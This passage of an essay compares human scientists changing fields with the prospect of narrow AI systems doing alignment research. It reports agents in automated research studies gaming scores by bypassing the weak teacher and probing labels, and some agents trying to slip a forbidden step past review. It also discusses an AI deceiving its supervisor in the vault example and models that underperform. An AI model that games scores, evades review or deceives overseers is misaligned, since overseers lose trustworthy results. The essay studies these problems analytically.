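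The experiment was also easier for outsiders than a real change of field would be. Schunn and Anderson deliberately chose a jargon-free question that a novice could understand. The computer listed the variables worth considering, and participants were given the theories. Schunn and Anderson acknowledge that the task did not cover forming research questions or proposing theories, which an outsider might find hardest.

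They contrast their findings with research on chess. A master can recognise good positions because he has seen many like them, but scientific discovery involves problems that are new even to specialists, so recognition helps less. On this view, a scientist's skill should transfer better than a chess master's. They also conclude that fairly general programs could automate substantial parts of scientific reasoning.

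These skills are general only across sciences. A rule about choosing values that are far apart is useful in psychology, chemistry and agriculture but doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or deceive a colleague. A machine could have all ten skills and still lack much of what people mean by general intelligence. It would not be narrow in the sense of being confined to one science, though, because the same rules would work wherever someone supplied the missing facts.

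Jan Maarten Schraagen had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, with a less abstract problem. He asked people to design a study of what consumers taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and a shop's own brand. Schraagen reported in *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (1993) that experts who lacked knowledge of the area still broke the problem down systematically. According to Schunn and Anderson, psychology professors from other areas worked as methodically as the specialists in taste, and more so than graduate students and undergraduates, but other specialists rated the outsiders' designs much lower. The designs were logical but would probably have failed for practical reasons that someone who had run taste experiments would know about.

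### Chemists and Soviet agriculture

Schunn and Anderson argue that research on social behaviour and research on memory are further apart than they look, because the two groups of psychologists attend different conferences, publish in different journals and ask different questions. The groups still share most of their statistics and the basic idea of an experiment on people, so a psychologist who moves from social behaviour to memory has not moved very far.

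In 1983, James Voss, Sherman Tyler and Laurie Yengo had tested scientists further outside their own field. They asked people to imagine being in charge of Soviet agriculture and having to raise crop yields that had been low for several years. The participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union; political scientists who specialised elsewhere, for example in Latin America; professors of chemistry; and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

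Both groups of political scientists spent a long time defining the problem, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time doing this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. So the political scientists from other areas kept part of a specialist's approach, as the outside psychologists did, while the chemists performed much like the students.

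Schunn and Anderson suggest that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but not the knowledge needed to use them, a less drastic explanation than that a chemist's skill is useless outside the natural sciences. Someone who has never heard of collective farms can't build a long argument about why farmers on them have little reason to work harder.

The chemists also had a different type of task. Schunn and Anderson asked participants to design experiments, and a computer returned results, so participants could find out that they were wrong. The chemists were interviewed about Soviet agriculture, a policy problem with no agreed answer, and could not run experiments. Both the subject and the type of work were therefore unfamiliar to them. To separate the two, researchers would have to ask the chemists to design an experiment on crop yields, which might bring out skills that the policy question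 did not.

All three studies tested people who were new to a field. In about 40 minutes, a scientist can show the knowledge and skills she brought with her but can't learn much. A chemist who read about Soviet farming for two years might well have sounded like a political scientist by the end, but evidence about that kind of learning has to come from scientists' careers.

### The pivot penalty

A scientist who moves to a new field loses time, and her early work there may be worse than what she would have done in her old field. Economists have measured part of this redirection cost on a large scale. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues examined about 26 million scientific papers and well over a million US patents to see whether work has less impact when its author has moved further from her earlier research.

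To measure the distance, they compared the journals that a paper cites with the journals that its author cited in her recent papers. Each set of references becomes a list of numbers, one for each journal. If **a** is the list for her past work and **b** the list for the new paper, the size of the move is

1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a standard measure of how similar they are. It equals 1 if a scientist's new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as her past papers, and 0 if it cites none of the same journals. For example, a psychologist whose past papers cite a memory journal eight times and a perception journal six times might write a new paper citing the memory journal six times and a genetics journal eight times. Only the memory journal is in both lists, so the products add up to 8 × 6 = 48. Each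 list has length 10, so the fraction is 48/100 and the move is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. If she had cited only genetics journals, the move would have been 1. For patents, Hill and colleagues used the technical categories of earlier inventions in place of journals.

They then checked how often a paper was a hit, meaning it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Authors who stayed closest to their previous work produced hits about 7% of the time, compared with about 2% for those who moved furthest. The hit rate fell fairly steadily with distance, and this drop has grown over the past five decades. It appeared in nearly all fields, among junior and senior researchers, and for both teams and people working alone.

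People who change fields may do so because their work was going badly, and then the move would not be the cause of the low impact. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that gave researchers an outside reason to move. When a journal retracts a paper, other researchers who had been building on it may have to find a new topic. These researchers shifted further from their earlier work than comparable researchers did, and the impact of their papers fell.

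The COVID-19 pandemic instead drew researchers from almost every field towards one urgent subject in 2020. Papers on the virus attracted enormous attention, but here too, impact was lower the further the authors had moved from their own fields. A virologist who turned to the new virus could use most of what she already knew, while an engineer who started modelling epidemics had to compete with people who had done so for twenty years.

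Hill and colleagues attribute much of the loss to missing knowledge. Influential papers tend to combine sources in mostly familiar ways and add something unusual, but papers by scientists who had moved far from their own field drew less on the established combinations. This resembles the laboratory result, in which the outside psychologists reasoned well but did not know which type of memory test to vary. This also fits the fact that the penalty has grown over time, since newcomers have more to catch up on as each field accumulates knowledge. Readers may also pay less attention to a stranger's work, so some of the loss could reflect reputation rather than quality.

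The figures do not show how long the disadvantage of changing fields lasts. Each measurement compares a paper with its author's recent work, so a scientist who stays in the new field soon counts as having hardly moved. She could write three weak papers after the change and then be as good as her new colleagues. The data also leave out people who tried a new subject and published nothing, so the true disadvantage is larger than the figures suggest.

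Even the largest moves between fields produced hits about 2% of the time. If these scientists had been unable to learn the new field, we would expect hits to be much rarer, except where a co-author supplied the knowledge. The penalty for moving is strong evidence that knowledge is specialised, but the hits are some evidence that the ability to acquire knowledge is general.

### Codebreakers at Bletchley Park

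Some famous moves between fields went much better. Before the Second World War, most British codebreakers had backgrounds in languages or classics. When the war began, the codebreaking headquarters at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, also took on mathematicians and chess players. Guessing words was no longer enough, because the German armed forces were using a machine called Enigma, whose settings produced an enormous number of possible ciphers.

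Alan Turing, who had written his doctoral thesis on mathematical logic, began part-time training with the codebreakers in 1938 and joined them full-time in September 1939. By the end of that year he had worked out how the German navy disguised the settings for its messages. By March 1940 a machine built to his design was helping to find the settings of other Enigma networks. He built on the work of Polish mathematicians, who had been reading Enigma messages for years and gave the British their results in July 1939.

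The Polish mathematicians who worked on Enigma are an equally good example of specialists redirected to a new field. In 1929 the Polish cipher bureau gave a course in codebreaking to about twenty mathematics students in Poznań, and it later hired three of them. One of them, Marian Rejewski, worked out the internal wiring of the Enigma machine within a few months of starting full-time in 1932. He relied on the theory of permutations, a branch of algebra he already knew, and on documents that French intelligence had bought from a German official.

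Bill Tutte studied chemistry at Cambridge, then switched to mathematics, and came to Bletchley in 1941. Later that year his superiors gave him a long stretch of key from another German cipher machine, one that nobody in Britain had seen. His training course had taught him to write a key out in rows of a suitable length and look for repeats. He tried rows of 575 characters and noticed that the repeats ran diagonally, which meant 574 would be better. Since 574 is 14 × 41, he then tried 41, which turned out to be the number of positions on one of the machine's wheels. By January 1942 he and his colleagues had deduced the machine's whole structure.

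Tutte used a standard method he had learned a few months earlier. His own contribution was to notice the diagonal and do the arithmetic that showed what it meant. The course could be short because it only had to teach the specific part.

The chess players did well too. Hugh Alexander, a former British champion, joined in early 1940 and by 1942 led the section that worked on naval Enigma. His friend Stuart Milner-Barry, another leading player, became head of the section that worked on army and air force Enigma. Their success is compatible with the finding that chess lessons hardly improve unrelated skills, because the recruiters were selecting very able people and chess was one of the ways they found them. Alexander also had a first-class degree in mathematics from Cambridge, and Milner-Barry had studied classics there.

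When Britain urgently needed people who could read Japanese messages, the codebreaker John Tiltman set up a course of about six months, mostly for students of Latin and Greek. Specialists in Japanese had thought that far too short. The graduates couldn't have discussed a novel in Japanese, but many of them could translate military messages, because the course taught them the written vocabulary they would need and little else.

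Codebreaking by machine was also a young subject in 1939. A mathematician who arrived at Bletchley had less experience than the existing staff, but nobody had spent twenty years on the problem he had to solve. An engineer who took up epidemics in 2020 entered a field where some specialists did have that much experience.

### Physicists in biology

Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist in Germany. In 1932 he heard the physicist Niels Bohr speculate that biology might contain puzzles as deep as those of quantum physics, and he began to spend his spare time with geneticists. In 1935 he, the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky and the radiation physicist Karl Zimmer published a paper on how radiation causes mutations. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology to work on fruit flies, but found their genetics hard to understand and turned to viruses that infect bacteria.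 In 1939 he and the biochemist Emory Ellis described how these viruses multiply in bursts.

Delbrück's best-known experiment, from 1943, drew on the mathematical skill he brought from his own field. Some bacteria survive an attack by a virus, and their descendants survive too. The experiment tested whether contact with the virus makes a few bacteria resistant, or whether they were already resistant through mutations that arose earlier as the bacteria multiplied. The biologist Salvador Luria thought of growing many separate cultures, exposing each to the virus and counting the survivors, and Delbrück worked out the mathematics.

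If the virus itself makes each bacterium resistant with a small, equal probability, the number of survivors in a culture follows a Poisson distribution, for which

variance = mean.

If the mutations come earlier, a few cultures will have very large numbers of survivors. A mutation five generations before the end leaves 2⁵ = 32 resistant descendants, while one in the last generation leaves only one or two. The variance in survivors across cultures should then be much larger than the mean. In some of Luria and Delbrück's experiments it was more than fifty times as large, so the mutations had come earlier.

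The statistics were routine for a physicist, but applying them to bacteria was new, and Luria supplied the knowledge of how to grow and infect the cultures. Delbrück had originally hoped that studying biology would lead to new physical laws, but it never did.

Francis Crick earned his first degree in physics and spent the war designing naval mines. In 1947, at 31, he decided to study biology. He learned organic chemistry and biology largely from books, spent two years in a laboratory that studied cells, and then joined a group in Cambridge that used X-rays to find the shapes of proteins. In 1953 he and James Watson, an American biologist, published the structure of DNA.

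Crick's physics was directly useful when he helped derive a theory of the pattern that a helix produces when X-rays pass through it. But gaps in his knowledge, and in Watson's, nearly ruined the project several times. Their first model, in 1951, put the wrong part of the molecule on the inside, and the chemist Rosalind Franklin saw at once that it could not be right. In 1952, when the biochemist Erwin Chargaff visited Cambridge, Crick could not remember the chemical differences between the four bases, the units that carry the genetic message. In early 1953, Watson was trying to fit the bases together in the forms shown in textbooks until Jerry Donohue, a chemist who shared their office, told him that the textbooks were wrong.

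About five years after he changed fields, Crick still lacked basic facts, and people nearby supplied them. The psychologists who designed memory experiments while working alone at a computer had no such help. Colleagues nearby can have much of the specialised knowledge that a newcomer lacks, which makes changing fields easier for anyone who knows whom to ask.

| Person | Earlier training | Start in the new field | Major result |
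|---|---|---|---|
| Rejewski | Mathematics | Course in 1929, full-time in 1932 | Wiring of Enigma, by the end of 1932 |
| Turing | Mathematical logic | Part-time in 1938, full-time in 1939 | Codebreaking machine in use, 1940 |
| Tutte | Chemistry, then mathematics | 1941 | Structure of an unseen cipher machine, January 1942 |
| Delbrück | Theoretical physics | Spare time from 1932, full-time in 1937 | Growth of viruses, 1939, and origin of mutations, 1943 |
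| Crick | Physics | 1947 | Structure of DNA, 1953 |

The codebreakers took between a few months and two years to become useful, and the physicists took longer. The dates are of first successes, so they only roughly show when each person became competent. They also depend on luck, since a physicist who learned as much biology as Crick but shared an office with different people might have had no famous result.

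### Remembered successes

Historians write about people like Crick because they succeeded, so a list of such people can be misleading. At the hit rates Hill and colleagues found, 5,000 scientists who each wrote one paper in a field far from their own would produce 100 hits (2%). If they stayed in their own fields, they would produce 350 (7%). A hundred hits is plenty for a history of science, and since the other 4,900 papers would attract little notice, a reader could easily conclude that changing fields is a good idea.

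The scientists who changed fields successfully were also unusual. The Polish bureau kept three students out of about twenty, and Bletchley recruited many of its mathematicians through personal contacts at Cambridge and Oxford. They worked in wartime with an urgent purpose, good colleagues and rapid feedback, since a correct decryption produced readable German. A middle-aged researcher who changes subject in peacetime usually has none of these advantages.

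The bias matters a great deal when estimating how hard it normally is for scientists to change fields. It matters less when asking what human specialists can do, because a single clear success is enough to show that a trained physicist can become a biologist. A failure is harder to interpret, since a physicist who gives up on biology after two years may have lacked the ability or may have run out of money or patience. We would need to know that she had good teaching, enough time and a real wish to succeed before concluding that she lacked the ability.

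Few career records meet this standard, so they provide hardly any good evidence of scientists with narrow capacity. They provide much better evidence of scientists who start badly in a new field because their knowledge is narrow, but become good at it within a few years.

### Redirection cost and the limits of a machine

An AI researcher might also look narrow because nobody has yet trained it in anything else. Testing it once in an unfamiliar field, as Schunn and Anderson tested the social psychologists, would show only what it could do before training in that field. To find its limits, developers would have to train it in the new field and see where it stopped improving.

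A simple model of learning shows why a short course of training is not enough. Let skill after an amount of training *t* be

*S*(*t*) = *M*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)),

where *M* is the highest level the learner can reach and *τ* measures how slowly it gets there. One system might have *M* = 100 and *τ* = 10, and another *M* = 30 and *τ* = 3. After one unit of training, their scores are about 9.5 and 8.5, which a noisy test could hardly tell apart. After ten units they are about 63 and 29. The first system was narrow in knowledge and needed more teaching. The second, if competence begins at 50, is narrow in capacity, and no amount of the same training will change that.

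A learning curve that flattens below competence and stays there as training continues would therefore be evidence of narrow capacity. It would be convincing only if a broader system of similar size, trained on the same material, became competent. Otherwise the material might be at fault, just as a chemist might fail to learn Soviet politics from a bad book. Several groups would have to try different training methods, because a system that fails with one method might succeed with another. They would also have to let the system use reference works, notes and other programs, since Crick's example shows how much a researcher can borrow from the people around him.

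Tests of whether a narrow system can learn a new field should use fields that people hope to leave out of it, such as manipulating people or breaking into computers. Whether a biology system can learn geology matters much less. Testers would also need to be sure that the system was really trying, because it might do badly for lack of effort, just as a person who doesn't want to change jobs may do badly on an aptitude test.

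No such experiment could prove that the limit is permanent. Failure after a certain amount of training shows that redirecting the system takes more than that amount, and somebody with more money or a better method might still succeed. For some purposes, a lower bound is good enough. If turning a biology system into a hacking system cost as much as building one from nothing, a thief would gain little by stealing it.

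The difficulty of retraining human specialists protects against misuse to some extent, because learning a new field takes years and each person has to do it separately. Crick's six years of learning produced one new biologist. A developer, or a thief, who retrained an AI system would only have to do it once and could then copy the result as often as the available computers allowed. A system that was expensive to retrain could therefore still be dangerous, unless retraining it even once cost more than anyone would spend.

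## Alignment research as a specialty

How narrow an alignment researcher could be depends partly on what the work requires. Geology and memory research each have methods and facts that a newcomer can learn in a few years. Alignment research is younger and less uniform, with some parts resembling engineering and others philosophy. An AI might be able to do some parts without understanding the rest.

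### Scores, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith divides research by how people judge it. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and which explanation fits the results. He counts mathematics as normal science because people can check proofs reliably. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question by the time people need an answer, so they have to rely on thinking and argument.

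Progress in reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user believes, can be measured. A researcher presents a model with users who hold wrong opinions, counts how often it agrees with them, and tries training methods until the count falls. This work mostly requires coding and statistics. Suppose the model agrees with 40 of 100 users before training and 32 of another 100 afterwards. If the training had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about a quarter of the time. With 1,000 users in each group and the same percentages, it would occur less than once in a thousand times.

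Carlsmith's examples of normal science include a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained a language model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One explanation was that insecure code itself had this effect, and another was that the model had learned to behave like someone who wants to harm the user. Betley and colleagues therefore trained another copy on similar examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become malicious, which counts against the first explanation. Anyone who can program could have run this second experiment, but the skill was in seeing that the two explanations predicted different results.

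In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the conceptual problem of how to make an AI report what it knows when nobody can check. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. During training, people reward answers that look right to them. An AI that reports where the diamond is will therefore get the same rewards as an AI that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe, until somebody tampers with the camera. Researchers look for a training method that favours the honest AI, and then try to imagine how it could fail. This requires reasoning about minds and goals, including what the supervisor believes, what the AI represents, and what the training encourages. Much of the work is ill-structured, like the design task that PF failed.

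The mathematician who did poorly at reading eyes might still do well on the vault problem, which involves no faces. But someone who reasons well about how a machine might fool its supervisor also knows a lot about how to fool one. Carlsmith accepts that alignment research involves more dangerous topics than most sciences do, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. He thinks the extra risk is worth taking, partly because developers already train leading models on internet text that covers all of these topics.

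Carlsmith's division is based on how people judge research, so it is little help in working out how much ability the research takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith would not call it conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Solving a problem with a score might also take a brilliant idea, so a machine confined to scored work would not necessarily be less capable than one that wrote philosophy.

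An AI that could not do conceptual research might still be very useful. Carlsmith expects a safe superintelligence to require a lot of conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that an AI able to match top human alignment researchers would not require as much. Automated experiments could also show how well people can supervise work they do not understand. For example, developers could leave recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with the model's help. A supervision method that worked there might also work for conceptual questions, though nobody could be sure.

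He also doubts that the work requires much in the way of goals. The field aims at a distant result, but each system could do a short task without caring what happens afterwards. A system that studies the inside of a neural network may not need to know much about its own situation either. Scientist AI rests on the same hope, which is more plausible for work that can be scored than for a problem that takes a year to define.

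### Proving theorems for someone else

Some alignment research is mathematics, which looks like the best place for a narrow system. One example is infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an agent gives each of its hypotheses a probability, and the theory works best if one of them is exactly true. The real world is too complicated for that. Infra-Bayesianism therefore lets the agent work with a whole set of probability distributions. In its simplest form, the agent values an action *a* by its worst case,

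*V*(*a*) = min*ₚ* E*ₚ*[*U*(*a*)],

where *U* measures how good the outcome is and the minimum runs over every distribution *P* in the set. Suppose plan A is worth 100 if it works and nothing otherwise, while plan B is always worth 70. An agent that put A's chance of success at 80% would choose A, because 0.8 × 100 = 80. An agent that knew only that the chance was between 60% and 90% would value A at 60 and choose B.

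In an online discussion, a sceptic argued that a specialised AI could speed up this programme only as much as random mathematicians could, by proving theorems and solving problems that somebody else had stated. In the sceptic's view, it could not understand the research goals or contribute to the parts that need the hardest thinking.

A mathematician who is stuck on a proof often adds an assumption that makes it easier. A standard one in this area is that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. The resulting theorem would be correct, but it would not cover the situations the theory exists to handle. Someone who knew why Kosoy and Appel wanted the theorem would reject the assumption at once. General-purpose models can already prove research-level theorems, so choosing which theorems are worth proving may soon take up most of the human effort in such a programme.

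The sceptic also claimed that any system able to supply enough of the hardest thinking would be smart enough to be dangerous, and that building a safe one would take people at least as many hours of hard thinking as it could replace within, say, twenty years. If so, automating alignment research would not save people any hard thinking.

Another participant replied that the claim about hours was ridiculously overconfident, because many tasks take less time to check than to do. Reviewing a paper, for example, is quicker than writing one. This participant asked whether the best models at the time were specialised, dangerous, or unable to do the hard part, since the argument seemed to require one of the three. They also estimated that, with fairly ordinary precautions, using roughly human-level systems inside a company for months carried a takeover risk far below 0.1%.

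The objection about checking is a good one, at least for mathematics. The 0.1% figure has no more evidence behind it than the claim it was offered in reply to. Neither side gave an example of a system making a conceptual advance in alignment, so the sceptic's distinction between proving theorems and knowing what they are for still stands. The claim that the second ability must be dangerous is still unsupported.

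### Experts whom the client cannot judge

In a comedy sketch called "The Expert", a client asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, uses the sketch in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) to argue that people who hand alignment over to a machine would be like the client, because they would not know what to ask for and would misunderstand the answers.

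He adds that ignorant clients cannot even choose a good expert. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who observed that a company run by people with bad taste cannot hire a good designer, because they cannot recognize one from a portfolio. Similarly, someone who knows little about alignment could not tell which of an AI's answers to reward in training. Worst of all, the client does not notice the failure, so trial and error cannot correct it.

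Wentworth imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. The model produces the sort of text that usually follows such a question. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model confirms that it is not trying to deceive anybody, and their boss decides to trust the answer. But the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler. He thinks the best remedy is for the client to learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

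One reviewer of the essay objected that it is easier to understand an idea than to invent it. The reviewer pointed out that if this were mostly false, someone who had completely solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong answer. But the reviewer conceded that an AI that learned to explain itself on topics people can check might not explain itself well on alignment, and that a reckless company might follow its own AI's reckless advice.

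How far the objection helps depends on the judge. Suppose that a share *p* of an AI's ideas are good, and that the judge accepts a share *a* of the good ideas and a share *b* of the bad ones. The share of accepted ideas that are good is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With invented numbers, and a judge who accepts 90% of the good ideas:

| Ideas that are good | Bad ideas the judge accepts | Accepted ideas that are good |
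|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 19% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% |

A better judge of the AI's ideas helps much more here than doubling their quality. A computer that checks formal proofs accepts almost no bad ones, so a client who can't evaluate proofs can still safely accept them for theorems already stated in formal language. No such checker exists for solutions to the vault problem.

The judge may also do worse with machines than with people. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers train AI systems to win human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Machines also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested, a mistake a human researcher is unlikely to make.

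Poor judgement does less damage in other sciences because later work corrects it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists believed in it for decades, with little harm, until experiments and Einstein's theory persuaded them to give it up. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, they may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

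### What the rest of the team supplies

Human specialists usually work for people who know enough to use their advice. Jerry Donohue contributed one fact from his own field when he told Watson that the textbooks had the wrong forms of the DNA bases. It mattered because Watson was trying to build a model of DNA and could see at once how to use it. Donohue did not need to know how work on the model was going. A narrow contributor is useful because somebody with a wider view sets the question and judges the answer, so an expert in one subject can be very valuable to a team without being able to replace it.

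Most automated research so far has relied on people in this way. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) surveys several systems and records what people supplied to each. People gave the AI Scientist, which writes whole papers on machine learning, a topic or a template. They gave a system that worked for six days on a computational physics project its field, a selected body of knowledge and fixed points for review. Google's Co-Scientist proposed hypotheses, which human collaborators tested in the laboratory. Denario, which covers several disciplines, relies on people to decide whether a result is new. Its known failures include invented data and mathematics that looks formal but proves nothing.

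These systems are not narrow, but the division of labour would suit a narrow one. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar division in the early stages of automated alignment, when AI agents would run experiments and look for faults while people set the targets, judge whether results hold outside the laboratory, and combine the evidence. Later, agents would propose whole new lines of research, and people would act more like a grant-making body. By then the agents would also have a wider view of the research, so the hope of a narrow researcher would no longer apply to them.

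Putting evidence together sounds like clerical work, but it can be the hardest part. Suppose that five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. But perhaps the tests share an assumption, such as that the AI cannot tell when someone is testing it. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false and that all five tests then miss, the chance of missing the AI is at least 10%, more than 300 times higher. Each test could still have a 20% chance of missing when considered alone. A specialist who ran one test perfectly would have no reason to notice the problem. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be more common when copies of one AI do all the research, because the copies have the same training.

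### Anthropic's two studies

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents did alignment research on problems people had chosen. Both depended on a score. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studied how a weak AI can train a stronger one. This stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise machines smarter than they are. A small language model labelled examples, sometimes wrongly, and a larger model learned from the labels. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies was better.

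The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is how well the larger model does after learning from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or about 800 hours in total, and their best method reached 0.97 at a cost of roughly $18,000. The agents shared findings on a forum and could invent methods, whereas the two people were tuning existing ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test more like practice material, so 0.97 probably overstates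 how good the method is.

The results on other problems are a better guide. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people applied two of the agents' best methods to new kinds of data. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the infrastructure Anthropic uses to train its products. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they extracted the model's own preferences too crudely, and they tried only one idea. They also concluded the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data in front of them.

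Some of the exploitation was cheating. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also found correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work.

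People helped these agents more by choosing the problem than by managing the work. Agents did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point helped, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas, though they still nearly tripled the human score. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of research taste. It also warns that the team picked a problem unusually well suited to automation and that the result does not mean today's models are general-purpose alignment scientists.

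In the second study, by Chen and colleagues, agents repaired faults in small models. Each of the ten faults had three to five tests, and a repair's score on a test was the fraction of the distance to a perfect result that it covered. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, so they could not succeed by fixing a fault in only one setting. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, have an ordinary average of about 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and a zero on any test makes the geometric mean zero.

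These repairs carried over better than those in the first study. On a test the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untreated model for all ten faults. The repairs the researchers selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the early version's score in a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

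Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. Human ideas could still have helped both sets, since every run began with a survey of the published literature.

Repairs still failed to generalise when agents worked on only one test. When asked for more original methods, the agents produced one that did much better in audits for power seeking and another that did worse for sycophancy. Nobody checked whether the repairs would survive a long period of further training on other tasks. The agents also could not work on faults too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test.

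Both studies used general-purpose versions of Claude, so they show that machines can automate some alignment work, but not that a narrow system could do it. The agents read papers, wrote code and described their methods in prose. A few tried to slip a forbidden step past review, using the kind of reasoning that people would hope to leave out of a narrow system. The descriptions weren't needed for scoring, because a program could have tested the repaired model. But Chen and colleagues wanted them so that people could understand and check the methods, and a system too narrow to explain itself would be harder to supervise.

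### Systems trained for research

No 2026 system appears to have been trained only on alignment research. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, describes specialised scientific programs as sophisticated but usually confined to well-defined domains. It cites AlphaFold's development as an example of a move from narrow systems towards more universal ones.

*SAIL* (2026) is the nearest thing to a system trained for research. It is an open model for reading scientific literature, writing code and carrying out multi-step research tasks, with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Its developers use agents built on leading AI models to study the tasks it fails and to turn papers and code into new training problems. They train it on these problems and repeat the process. This training is specialised, but it covers science as a whole and relies on general-purpose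 models. The developers wanted a better scientific assistant and were not testing whether it would stay incompetent at everything else.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared models trained to judge scientific ideas in one field with a model trained across fields. The specialised models were consistently better in biology and social science, which had plenty of data. In biology, the general model correctly judged whether an idea was feasible about 56.7% of the time, and the specialised model did 5.4 percentage points better. In chemistry and medicine, which had less data, the general model was sometimes better. Alignment is a young field with few experts and few finished examples of good work, which Carlsmith lists among the obstacles to automating it. A model trained to judge only alignment ideas would probably have the same shortage of data.

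More data might not keep such a system narrow either. Training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests, so practice at conceptual alignment problems might also make a system better at building more powerful AI. A comment on Carlsmith's essay suggests that building more powerful AI may be easier to automate than alignment research, because its results eventually show up in measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on fallible human judgement. *SAIL*'s training method also favours work with clear results, because it relies on noticing when the model has failed. That is easy when a program crashes, but much harder when a proposed solution to the vault problem contains a mistake that no one has thought of yet.
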